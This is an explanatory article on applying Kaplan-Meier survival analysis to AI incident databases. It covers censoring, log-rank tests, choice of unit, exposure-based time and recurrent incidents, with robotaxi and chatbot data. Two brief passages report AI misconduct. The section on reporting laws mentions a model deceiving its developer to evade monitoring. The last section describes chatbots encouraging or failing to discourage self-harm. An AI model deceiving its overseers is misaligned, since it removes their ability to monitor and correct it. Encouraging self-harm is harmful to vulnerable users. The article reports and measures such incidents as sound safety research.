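# Kaplan-Meier time-to-incident curves from AI incident databases: can they compare deployed systems?

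## What is a time-to-incident curve, and where would its data come from?

A time-to-incident curve plots the estimated share of AI systems that have had no incident against the time since each one went into service. An incident is a harm, or under some definitions a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, an insurer pricing cover for a robotaxi fleet or a regulator deciding where to send inspectors might want to know which of two deployed systems goes longer without an incident. Medical statisticians draw the same kind of graph for patients, with death or relapse in place of the incident. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958.

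For AI systems, the data for a time-to-incident curve would have to come from incident databases, which collect reports of harms or failures involving AI. These reports come from news coverage, volunteers and legally required filings.

### The curve and its terms

The curve follows units. A unit may be a product, a single vehicle, an installation at one customer's site or a user account. For each unit, let T be the time from deployment to its first incident. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a unit has had no incident by time t:

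S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall.

The hazard, h(t), is the rate of first incidents at time t among units that have had none so far. If 200 delivery robots reach their sixth month without an incident and four of them have one during that month, the hazard is about 0.02 per month. The two quantities carry the same information in different forms, since

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

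A constant hazard of 0.02 per month gives S(12) = exp(−0.24), or about 0.79. So does a hazard of 0.04 for six months followed by zero for six months, and so does the reverse order. All three systems have the same S(12), but a buyer would much prefer the one whose incidents came early and then stopped, if that pattern held.

Suppose ten hospitals install the same scheduling tool. The curve shows the estimated share of installations that are still free of incidents. It starts at 1 and stays flat until month two, when one installation has its first incident and the curve drops to 0.9. In month four, a hospital that has had no incident cancels its contract. The curve does not fall, but a small tick marks the cancellation. In month six, another installation has an incident. Eight installations were still under observation just before it, so the curve falls by an eighth of its height, to about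 0.79, and then stays flat to the edge of the plot. A rival supplier's tool would have its own curve on the same axes, and the tool with the higher curve in any given month has the larger estimated incident-free share.

The cancelled contract is an example of right-censoring, in which the analyst knows only that the unit had no incident before observation stopped. Most right-censoring occurs because many units are still running without an incident on the freeze date, the day the analyst copies the database. Their eventual T is unknown, but the estimator still uses their incident-free time.

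The at-risk set at time t is the set of units still under observation and without an incident just before t. At month six, it consists of the eight installations. Time is measured from each unit's own deployment, so a robot that entered service in January 2025 and one that entered in January 2026 both belong to the at-risk set at month three, although their third months fall a year apart.

The standard curve records only first incidents and does not show how severe they were. A fatal crash and a scraped bumper produce the same kind of step unless the analyst's definition of an incident distinguishes between them.

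### Five facts for every unit

To place a unit on the curve, an analyst needs to know:

1. the date of its deployment;
2. the date of its first incident, if it had one;
3. the last date on which anyone was watching it;
4. the reason observation ended, such as an incident, the freeze date, withdrawal from service or loss of contact;
5. the rule by which an event counts as an incident.

The first four facts reduce to a duration and a yes-or-no flag. A robot that entered service on 1 March 2025 and hit a pedestrian on 1 September contributes 184 days and a "yes". An identical robot that started the same day and was still running without incident when the analyst froze the data on 1 December contributes 275 days and a "no". The fifth fact has to be the same for every unit on the plot, or at least known for each.

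Dates can be harder to establish for an AI system than for a patient's surgery. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the problematic algorithmic components entered the decision process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care.

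### How a record gets into each source

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Anyone can submit a source, typically a news article or a court filing, through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The source must describe a specific event. The editor also applies a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If the event is new to the database, the editor gives it a numeric incident ID and adds a title, a date and a short description. Later articles about the same event go under the same ID.

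Someone outside the database has to notice an event before it can be recorded there, and that is rarely the company running the system. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 of the database's incidents from 2020 to 2026, after screening out scams, misinformation and other cases they judged less relevant to governance. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court proceedings revealed the other 456.

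The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, and in July 2026 it credited one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the database's total. The next named contributor had 93. What Atherton researches therefore affects which incidents enter the database. Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo prompted a search back through local coverage, which produced a cluster of Kosovan records.

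The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. Paeth and colleagues counted a little over 750 incidents in their 2025 paper. Editors added 148 between the start of May and the end of July 2026, bringing the highest ID to 1618. By 21 September, the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed Incident 1697. The number of live records is probably somewhat lower than the highest ID, since editors retire duplicates.

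Much of this material concerns what people did with AI tools, and a smaller part concerns products that failed in service. Of the 148 new records, Atherton grouped 27 under scams and fraud and 25 under political influence operations. Robotaxis, delivery robots, clinical navigation and other systems acting in the physical world accounted for 18. In MIT's published classification of the whole database, the most common primary purpose of the AI system is generating deepfake video. If the sources do not identify the tool behind a fake, Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to tag a general class rather than guess the developer.

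The second large source is almost entirely automated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters them by event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label is used for the event. Another model writes the title, summary and tags from three of the articles and checks whether the event is already in the database. The pipeline gathers articles for four days, so later coverage will probably be recorded as a separate event.

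In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards. The OECD puts the number added each day at around 10 in one passage and at 30 in another. The monitor cannot have averaged 30 a day since its present method began in November 2024, because that would produce more records than the entire list contains. The total also includes entries that involve no deployed system. For example, one November hazard is a Federal Reserve survey in which market participants named AI as a risk to financial stability.

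Some incident data comes from reports that companies must file by law, whether or not a journalist covers the incident. In the United States, automated vehicles have the longest record of such reports. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at the time or within the preceding 30 seconds. The reports include the vehicle's make, model year and mileage, and the circumstances of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had introduced rules for test vehicles in 2014. Companies had to report within ten days any collision that caused injury, death or property damage. They also had to file a yearly report of how many miles each test vehicle drove autonomously each month.

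Newer laws extend the idea beyond vehicles, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act requires a "serious incident" to be reported within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days in other cases. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable models, allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European definition rests mainly on harm that has happened. The Californian one also covers some events that may have hurt no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

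### The five facts set against the fields

| Fact | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Federal crash reports | California test-vehicle filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment date | No field | No field | No field; model year and mileage only | First month with miles, as a proxy |
| Incident date | Yes, with fallbacks | Yes, but may be the date of the news | Yes | Yes |
| Last date observed | No field | No field | No field | Last month with miles, as a proxy |
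| Reason observation ended | No field; a linked response may mention suspension | No field | No field | No field |
| Counting rule | Harm or near harm | Harm; hazards carry a separate label | Crashes within the terms of the order | Collisions with injury, death or damage |

Incident 1544 is a typical record in the AI Incident Database. It describes a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 and was swept into a waterway. The record has an incident date and fields for the developer, deployer and implicated systems, where an editor can tag the company and the product. It has no field for the day that car, or Waymo's San Antonio service, began carrying passengers.

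Even the incident date needs care. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event, or of the first harm in an ongoing episode. If neither can be established, editors use the date of a lawsuit, complaint or recall, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source. Some records have no date in Atherton's list, including one of a fatal crash into a Texas home in which the driver of a Tesla reportedly said driver assistance was on. The OECD's dates can be closer to the news coverage than to the harm. Its record of Italy's €805 million fine on Meta, over a Facebook feature that went through users' private photos, is dated 14 November 2026, although the feature must have been in use well before the fine.

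Incident databases do contain some evidence that deployments have ended. The AI Incident Database lets editors attach responses to an incident, and suspending the system is one recognised kind of response. Mumtaz and colleagues searched the reports for keywords and found signs of a recall, suspension or shutdown in 57.5% of their incidents. These withdrawals all followed an incident, so they don't include products that were retired without one.

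A researcher can sometimes fill an empty cell from other sources. Robotaxi companies tend to announce the day they open in a new city, and a public agency's contract may give a start date for its software. But the researcher must already know which system to look up, and of the sources in the table, only California's mileage filings routinely list units that never had an incident.

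## How does the Kaplan-Meier estimator use systems that are still running?

The Kaplan-Meier estimator can use a deployment that is still running. It counts the deployment as at risk of an incident for as long as someone has observed it, then leaves it out of later steps in the curve. This works if systems that are no longer observed are as prone to incidents afterwards as those that remain under observation.

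In 1952 Meier, at Johns Hopkins University, came across a paper by Major Greenwood on how long cancer patients live. A year later Kaplan, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, became interested in the vacuum tubes inside undersea telephone cables. In both fields, some patients are still alive or some tubes still working when the report is due. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (Stalpers and Kaplan, 2018) reports that earlier analysts could reliably calculate five-year survival only by following every patient for at least five years. Kaplan and Meier submitted separate manuscripts, the journal recommended a joint paper, and they took four years to reconcile their approaches.

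Kaplan and Meier's 1958 paper, *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, shows how to estimate the share of a population that lasts beyond any given age when some of the sampled lifetimes are only partly observed. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the survival curve. The formula was not entirely new, and the paper credits a 1912 proposal that later writers seem to have forgotten.

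### The product-limit formula

To go eleven months without an incident, a system must first get through month 3. Having done that, it must get through month 6, and then month 11. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given that":

S(11) = P(T > 3) × P(T > 6 | T > 3) × P(T > 11 | T > 6)

This is true for any choice of dividing points. Kaplan and Meier placed them at the times when incidents occurred, which makes each factor easy to estimate. Suppose that n units are at risk just before one of these times and d of them have an incident. The estimated probability of getting through is then the fraction that did, 1 − d/n. Between incident times nobody under observation has an incident, so the estimated probability is 1 and the curve stays level. Multiplying the factors gives the product-limit formula, in which the hat marks an estimate:

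Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all incident times tⱼ up to t

Each factor depends only on the units at risk at that moment. A system last seen in month 5 counts toward n at month 3 but not after month 5, and the analyst doesn't need to know what happened to it afterward. If there is no censoring, the formula reduces to the share of units still free of incidents. Kaplan and Meier also proved that, of all possible survival functions, this estimate makes the observed data most probable.

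Databases often give dates only to the month, so an incident and a censoring can fall at the same recorded age. The convention is to treat the incident as coming first, so the censored unit still counts in n.

### Eight systems worked by hand

Suppose an analyst follows eight installations of one AI product. Three have their first incidents at months 3, 6 and 11. The other five have had no incidents when observation ends, at months 5, 9, 14, 18 and 20.

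| Month of incident | At risk just before, n | Incidents, d | 1 − d/n | Ŝ after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.729 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.547 |

The at-risk set falls from eight to six between the first two rows because one system had an incident and another was censored at month 5. The censoring at month 9 also removes one system from the set before the third row. After month 11, the curve stays at 0.547 until month 20, when the data end.

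Each row records a single incident, yet the drops get larger, from 0.125 to 0.146 to 0.182. We can see why by giving every system a weight of one eighth at the start. When observation of one system stops at month 5, the estimator in effect shares its weight equally among the six that remain, so each now has a weight of 7/48, or 0.146. The incident at month 6 removes that amount. Observation of another system stops at month 9 and its weight is shared in the same way, so the system that has its incident at month 11 has a weight of 0.182.

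Dropping the five censored systems would make the estimated share of incident-free systems zero beyond month 11, because the other three all had incidents by then. Yet three of the dropped systems ran longer than that without an incident. Greenwood pointed out this error in 1926. Treating the five as permanently safe gives 5/8, or 0.625, but this counts the system last seen at month 5 as incident-free for six further months that nobody observed.

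The surgeon William Halsted's 1894 report on radical mastectomy shows how large the second error can be. Halsted had operated on 50 women over less than five years, and 19 of them had died by the time of the report, a crude survival rate of 62%. Many of the others had been operated on only recently. When Stalpers and Kaplan reanalysed the cases with the Kaplan-Meier method, they estimated that 41% survived more than three years. Recent AI deployments would likewise make a product look safer than it is if an analyst divided the number with no incident by the number deployed.

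### Precision and the right-hand tail

Greenwood's formula gives the approximate variance of the estimate:

Var[Ŝ(t)] ≈ Ŝ(t)² × ∑ dⱼ/[nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)], over all incident times tⱼ up to t

For the eight systems at month 11, the calculation is

0.547² × [1/(8 × 7) + 1/(6 × 5) + 1/(4 × 3)] ≈ 0.040

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.20. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.94, so data from eight systems rule out very little. Statisticians have more accurate intervals for small samples, but these can't make up for the missing data.

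Kaplan and Meier also suggested converting the variance into an effective sample size, the number of fully observed units that would give the same precision. Here it is about 6.2, so censoring has reduced the information by the equivalent of roughly two systems out of eight. Dropping the censored systems would have removed five and given the wrong answer.

The last incident accounts for more than 60% of the sum in the variance calculation, because only four systems were then at risk. Later in the curve, Greenwood's formula understates the uncertainty because its sum changes only when an incident occurs. The standard error therefore stays at 0.20 through month 19, when only one system is left. One more incident would lower the curve to 0.365 if it occurred in month 12, to 0.273 in month 16 and to zero in month 19. Beyond month 20 the estimate is undefined, except that it must lie between zero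 and 0.547.

A long flat stretch at the end of a curve can mean that a product has become reliable or that hardly anyone is still watching it. Readers can tell the difference only if the plot gives the number at risk at several times. In *Which test for crossing survival curves?*, Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that 28% of the cancer studies with published survival curves did not report these numbers.

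The median, the time by which half the units have had an incident, is a common summary of a survival curve. The eight systems have no estimated median because their curve never falls to 0.5. An analyst can still report the restricted mean survival time, which is the average incident-free time within a fixed period and equals the area under the curve over that period. For the first 20 months, it is about 14.2 months per system.

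### What independent censoring requires

Sharing out the weight of a censored system makes sense only if that system has the same prospects as those that inherit its weight. Independent censoring is the formal version of this condition. For every time s at which a unit is censored, and every later time t, it requires that

P(T > t | censored at s) = P(T > t | T > s)

Among units with no incident up to time s, those that stop being observed at s must have the same chance of reaching a later time t without an incident as the whole group. Observation may stop for any reason that carries no information about the units' later incidents.

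Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, compared eight versions of this assumption from the statistical literature and found that they reduce to two. The condition above is the stronger one. The weaker one requires only that, at each age, the hazard among units under observation equals the hazard among all units that have had no incident by that age. If the units are independent draws from one population, the Kaplan-Meier estimate converges to the true curve as the sample grows if and only if the weaker condition holds. Predicting how the units still under observation will fare requires the stronger condition.

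We can't tell from the durations and yes-or-no flags whether either condition holds. Overgaard and Hansen proved that a model with independent censoring can reproduce any such data. Kaplan and Meier had made the same point in 1958, and added that many models with dependent censoring fit equally well. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, mainly from knowing why observation of each unit ended. For example, if a supplier withdraws a tool because complaints are mounting, the assumption of independent censoring fails.

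Sometimes the assumption fails for a whole sample but holds within parts of it. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, gives the example of a cancer study in which tumour grade affects both survival and the chance of losing contact with a patient. If losing contact is unrelated to survival among patients of the same grade, a separate curve for each grade is valid. Similarly, large hospitals might have more incidents with a scheduling tool and be more likely to renew their contracts. A single curve for all hospitals would then be biased, but separate curves for large and small hospitals might not be.

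### Staggered deployments and the freeze date

If the freeze date is 1 December 2026 and all five censored systems in the example were still running then, they must have entered service on 1 July 2026, 1 March 2026, 1 October 2025, 1 June 2025 and 1 April 2025. Their censoring times differ only because they were deployed on different dates.

A unit's censoring time is C = F − E, where E is its deployment date and F is the freeze date. Since F is the same for every unit, C is independent of the time to incident exactly when E is. *Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends* (Hansen, Overgaard and colleagues, 2017) concludes that stopping at a fixed date is harmless if later entrants have the same risk at each age as earlier ones. Unlike independent censoring in general, this condition can be tested, by drawing separate curves for units that entered at different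 times and checking whether they agree where they overlap.

Kaplan and Meier gave an example of estimating the share of items that last two years. A laboratory puts 100 items on test at the start of 1955, and 70 fail during the year. At the start of 1956 it adds 1,000 more, and 750 of these fail in their first year. Fifteen of the 30 survivors from the first intake also fail in 1956.

Only the first intake of 100 items was on test for two years, and 15 of them survived, which gives a two-year survival estimate of 0.15. The Kaplan-Meier estimator also uses the second intake's first-year results. Across both intakes, 280 of 1,100 items survived the first year, or 0.255. Of the 30 items whose second year the laboratory could observe, half survived it. Multiplying the two proportions gives an estimate of 0.127. Leaving out the 250 items that had survived one year when the test stopped would give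 15/850, or 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier called "an absurd result".

Combining the intakes is reasonable here because their first-year survival rates, 0.30 and 0.25, are close enough to have come from the same population. Hansen and colleagues simulated two groups from different populations. One had a constant hazard of 0.25 per unit of time and was observed until time 2. The other had a hazard of 0.50 and was observed only until time 1. With groups of equal size, the true share without an event at time 2 is 0.487. As the sample grows, the pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate approaches 0.539 instead, because after time 1 it uses only data from the safer group.

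In medicine such trends often come from better treatment. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers*, a study of kidney transplants, warns that patients who entered the register recently may survive longer because care has improved, so an analysis that ignores calendar time can be biased. The right-hand side of the curve then describes the patients who entered the register earliest and received the oldest care.

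AI products can have the same problem, since the version installed in 2026 may behave quite differently from the one installed in 2024. Updating every installation on the same day doesn't remove the problem. A system deployed two years before the update receives it at month 24 and a newer one receives it at month 2, so the two have different hazards at the same age.

If the curves for different deployment periods differ, Hansen and colleagues recommend reporting them separately and ending each one at the oldest age its units have reached. An analyst can extend the newer curves by assuming that the ratio between the newer and older units' hazards stays constant, but the data can support that assumption only up to the oldest age the newer units have reached.

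### Comparing two curves

Analysts usually use the log-rank test to decide whether two curves differ by more than chance. Its null hypothesis is that both groups have the same hazard at every age. Each time an incident occurs, the analyst calculates how many incidents would be expected in group A if the hazards were equal. If d incidents occur among the n units at risk in both groups, and nA of those units belong to A, the expected number is d × nA/n. The analyst subtracts the sum of these expected numbers from the number observed in A, squares the difference and divides by its variance. A large result is unlikely if the hazards are the same.

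Suppose the eight systems above are product A. Of eight installations of product B, five have incidents, at months 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and three are censored, at months 8, 12 and 16. At month 2, A has 8 of the 16 units at risk, so its expected number of incidents is 0.5. At month 3, it has 8 of the 15 units at risk, so the expected number is 0.533. Over all eight incidents, A's expected total is 4.16 and its actual total is 3. The variance is 1.98, which gives a test statistic of 0.68 and a p-value of about 0.41.

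By month 13, the curve has fallen to 0.547 for A and 0.234 for B. Products with identical hazards would produce a test statistic at least as large as the one for A and B about 40% of the time, even though A would look much safer on a plot.

The power of the test depends mainly on the number of incidents. Two groups of equal size need about 65 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled hazard at the 5% significance level. Running systems still matter because they count toward the at-risk sets, but if a thousand installations have only three incidents among them, the test can't distinguish two products unless the difference is very large.

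The test also relies on the same assumptions as the curves. Violations distort its result most when they differ between the groups, for instance when one supplier's installations are lost to follow-up more often than the other's.

The log-rank test is most powerful when one hazard is a constant multiple of the other. If one product is riskier early on and the other later, the differences cancel. In two of the patterns from the previous section, one product has a hazard of 0.04 per month for six months and then zero, and the other has zero for six months and then 0.04. With 1,000 units of each, the first product has about 113 more incidents than expected in the first half of the year and 100 fewer in the second. The net difference of 13 gives a p-value of about 0.21, even though the curves are at 0.79 and 1 at month six. The curves meet at month twelve, and would cross soon afterwards if the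 second product kept having incidents.

Survival curves often cross in medical research. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 175 studies in which 47% had curves that crossed. Researchers used the log-rank test in 70% of those.

Other tests can detect differences that the log-rank test misses. Dormuth and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the data from 18 cancer studies with crossing curves. The log-rank test showed no significant difference in any of them, but at least one of ten other tests did in nine. This comparison overstates the log-rank test's failure rate, since the researchers chose 15 of the studies partly for their non-significant log-rank results, and running ten other tests gives ten chances of a false positive. They recommend using a single test that is sensitive to both constant and crossing differences,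 without first testing which pattern the data follow.

Comparing average incident-free time is not a safe substitute, because two quite different curves can have the same area under them and therefore the same average. *Beyond Bonferroni* (Dormuth, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) advises against using this average, called the restricted mean, when hazards cross.

Even a test that detects the difference can't establish which product is safer, because that depends on the period a buyer cares about. A hospital signing a six-month contract would prefer the product whose incidents come late, while a hospital taking over an installation that has already run for six months would prefer the one whose incidents come early.

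## What is being compared: products, copies or amounts of use?

Records in the AI Incident Database usually name a product or a company, so the obvious unit is the product. If an analyst compares chatbot A with chatbot B on that basis, each group contains one unit. A's curve stays at 1 until its first incident, then falls to 0, because A was the whole at-risk set and 1 − 1/1 = 0. B's curve does the same on another date. Neither curve estimates the share of a population that stays free of incidents, and Greenwood's formula can't give a standard error because it would have to divide by zero.

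The log-rank test doesn't help, because its p-value for these two products is about 0.32 whether B lasts a day longer than A or ten years longer. When the first product has its incident, each has an expected count of 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the test statistic is (1 − 0.5)²/0.25 = 1. The second incident doesn't change the statistic, because only one product is left by then.

### Choosing a smaller unit

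A curve for one product needs many copies of it. Vehicles, customer sites and users can all serve as units, but each choice requires different records.

| Unit | What the curve estimates | What the analyst needs for every unit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or robot | Share of the fleet with no incident | Identity, first and last day in service, and any incidents |
| Installation | Share of customer sites with no incident | Start and end dates of the contract, and any incidents at that site |
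| User account | Share of users with no incident | Sign-up date, activity, closing date, and any harm linked to the account |
| Product within a class | Share of products of that kind with no incident | Launch and withdrawal dates, and any incidents, for a full list of such products |

Suppliers hold most of the records for the first three rows. An outsider might compile those for the last row from public sources, but a curve for a class compares kinds of product. It might show that companion chatbots have incidents sooner than customer-service chatbots, though a parent couldn't use it to decide which companion chatbot to avoid.

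American crash reports identify individual vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives each reported vehicle a code that links the reports about it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but a vehicle that has never crashed has no report and therefore no code.

Both sides of a comparison must also use the same unit. Waymo's safety data page gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Over their combined 200 miles, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet has one crashed vehicle in 100 miles, the same rate as the human drivers. An analyst who compared that rate with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would conclude that the robotaxi was twice as dangerous. In 2022, American police reports covered about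 5.9 million crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles, so in practice this mistake would overstate the robotaxi's relative crash rate by a factor of nearly 1.8.

Copies of one AI product are also less independent of each other than patients are, because they run the same software and one fault can affect many of them at once. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but a counting rule that includes near misses would record an incident for each car, probably with the same cause. Greenwood's formula would treat these as three independent incidents. If every fault affected three vehicles together, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times the calculated one.

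### Why calendar time misleads

Suppose two chatbots are equally safe for each user, with an average of one recordable incident per million user-months. A user-month is one person using the product for one month. The first chatbot has 1,000,000 users, so its first incident would come after one month on average. The second has 10,000 users, so its first would come after an average of 100 months, or more than eight years.

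If incidents arrive at a constant rate r per user-month and the product has N users, the probability that the product has had no incident by month t is

S(t) = exp(−rNt)

After a year this is about 0.000006 for the large chatbot and 0.89 for the small one, yet a user of either has the same 99.9988% chance of having no incident that year. The two curves, plotted against calendar time, would mainly show which chatbot has more users.

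Growth can also make a single product seem more dangerous. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but its crashes per mile fell (Enrico, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, 2026).

The usual remedy is to measure time by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could occur. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting cycles of use for a whole AI system, calls to the algorithm for a software component and miles for an automated vehicle. T becomes the amount of use before the first incident. A delivery robot that has covered 3,000 miles without an incident by the freeze date is censored at 3,000 miles and belongs to the at-risk set up to that mileage. Measured this way, the expected amount of use before the first incident is a million user-months for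 both chatbots.

Measuring time by amount of use makes sense if risk rises and falls with use. That is a reasonable assumption for collisions but less so for leaks of private data, which can happen on a day when nobody uses the system. Independent censoring must also hold when time is measured this way. The vehicles with the most miles by the freeze date may have driven mainly on fast, simple roads, while others drove slowly through city centres. The right-hand side of the curve would then be based mostly on easy miles.

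The strength of a clean record as evidence also depends on how much use it covers. In July 2026 Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). If "notable" meant a crash in which someone was injured, a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 such crashes per million miles would have a 78% chance of having none over that distance. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities, at 3.77 per million miles, would still have a 24% chance.

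### When incidents recur

Death ends a patient's record, but an AI system often goes back into service after an incident. The standard curve counts only the first incident. Suppose two scheduling tools each run at ten hospitals for a year. With each tool, five hospitals have a first incident, on the same dates. The first tool has no further incidents, but the second has nine more at each of its five hospitals. The two curves are identical and end at 0.5, although one tool had 5 incidents and the other had 50.

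The mean cumulative number of incidents includes the repeats. It is the average number of incidents per unit by time t, and its estimate is

M̂(t) = ∑ dⱼ/nⱼ, over all incident times tⱼ up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of incidents at time tⱼ, including repeat incidents, and nⱼ is the number of units still under observation, including those that have already had incidents. M̂(12) is 0.5 for the first tool and 5 for the second.

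A fleet of four delivery robots shows how the mean cumulative number of incidents differs from the Kaplan-Meier curve. Robot 1 has incidents at months 2 and 4. Observation of robot 2 stops at month 5 without an incident. Robot 3 has an incident at month 6, and robot 4 has none by then. The mean cumulative number at month 6 is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/3, or 0.83 incidents per robot. The Kaplan-Meier curve falls to 0.75 at month 2 and doesn't change at month 4, because it counts only each robot's first incident. It then halves to 0.375 at month 6, when only robots 3 and 4 are at risk. Both methods rely on independent censoring.

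A Poisson model can include exposure as well as repeated incidents. For unit i, the rate of incidents at time t is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is how much the unit is in use at that time and λ₀(t) is the rate per unit of use. The expected number of incidents by time t is

Λᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ₀(s) xᵢ(s) ds

A vehicle that drives twice as far in a month has twice as many expected incidents, and a parked one has none. The model also gives a first-incident curve, since the probability of no incident by time t is exp(−Λᵢ(t)). However, it assumes that one incident doesn't change the chance of another.

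*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a constant rate λ₀ for vehicles whose reliability stays the same, and a changing rate for vehicles that receive improvements during the test period. An analyst can estimate a constant λ₀ for each of two products by dividing its total incidents by its total use, without data on individual copies.

### Disengagements at four companies

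California's filings on test vehicles contain enough detail to fit such a model. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used them to study disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement occurred when the automated system or the test driver decided that the driver needed to take over. The companies reported monthly miles, the date of each disengagement and the vehicle's identity. The researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

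The table gives their totals and rates per thousand miles. The rates per vehicle-month come from dividing the same disengagements by the number of months each company's vehicles were active.

| Company | Vehicles | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Rate per vehicle-month | Rate per thousand miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710 | 0.145 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279 | 0.074 | 0.120 |
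| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98 | 0.207 | 0.593 |

The ranking depends on whether disengagements are counted per month or per mile. In an active month, a Cruise vehicle had about half as many disengagements as a Waymo vehicle. Per mile it had 46% more, because a Waymo vehicle drove about 1,750 miles in an active month and a Cruise vehicle about 615. The order of Zoox and Pony AI also reverses. If the rates were constant, the 95% confidence interval for Cruise's excess per mile would be 19% to 79%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

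A first-incident curve would have left out much of this information. Waymo's 123 vehicles can have at most 123 first disengagements, so the curve would have omitted at least 101 of the 224 disengagements. At Pony AI, two low-mileage vehicles accounted for every disengagement in the first 200 days, and the curve would have included only one from each.

Hong and colleagues tried three standard formulas for how λ₀ changes over time, and a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. The flexible curve fitted better for every company except Zoox, even after a penalty for its complexity. For Zoox, the best formula reduced to a constant rate. After allowing for mileage, they found no sign that some of a company's vehicles were more prone to disengagements than others. This supports treating the vehicles as interchangeable, but it doesn't rule out faults that affect many of them at once.

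These older figures describe prototypes with test drivers, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. A disengagement is not necessarily an incident, since a cautious driver may take over before anything has gone wrong. The miles also differed in difficulty. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, which may explain part of its high rate.

### Estimating exposure for chatbots

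Chatbot companies don't have to file anything like California's monthly mileage figures, so researchers have to estimate exposure from scattered figures. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues tried to do this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) for conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

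The estimate of weekly American chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. It assumes that 18% were in the United States and uses ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gives about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot and every week of both years. They then used OpenAI's evaluations of its models to estimate that 60% of the replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

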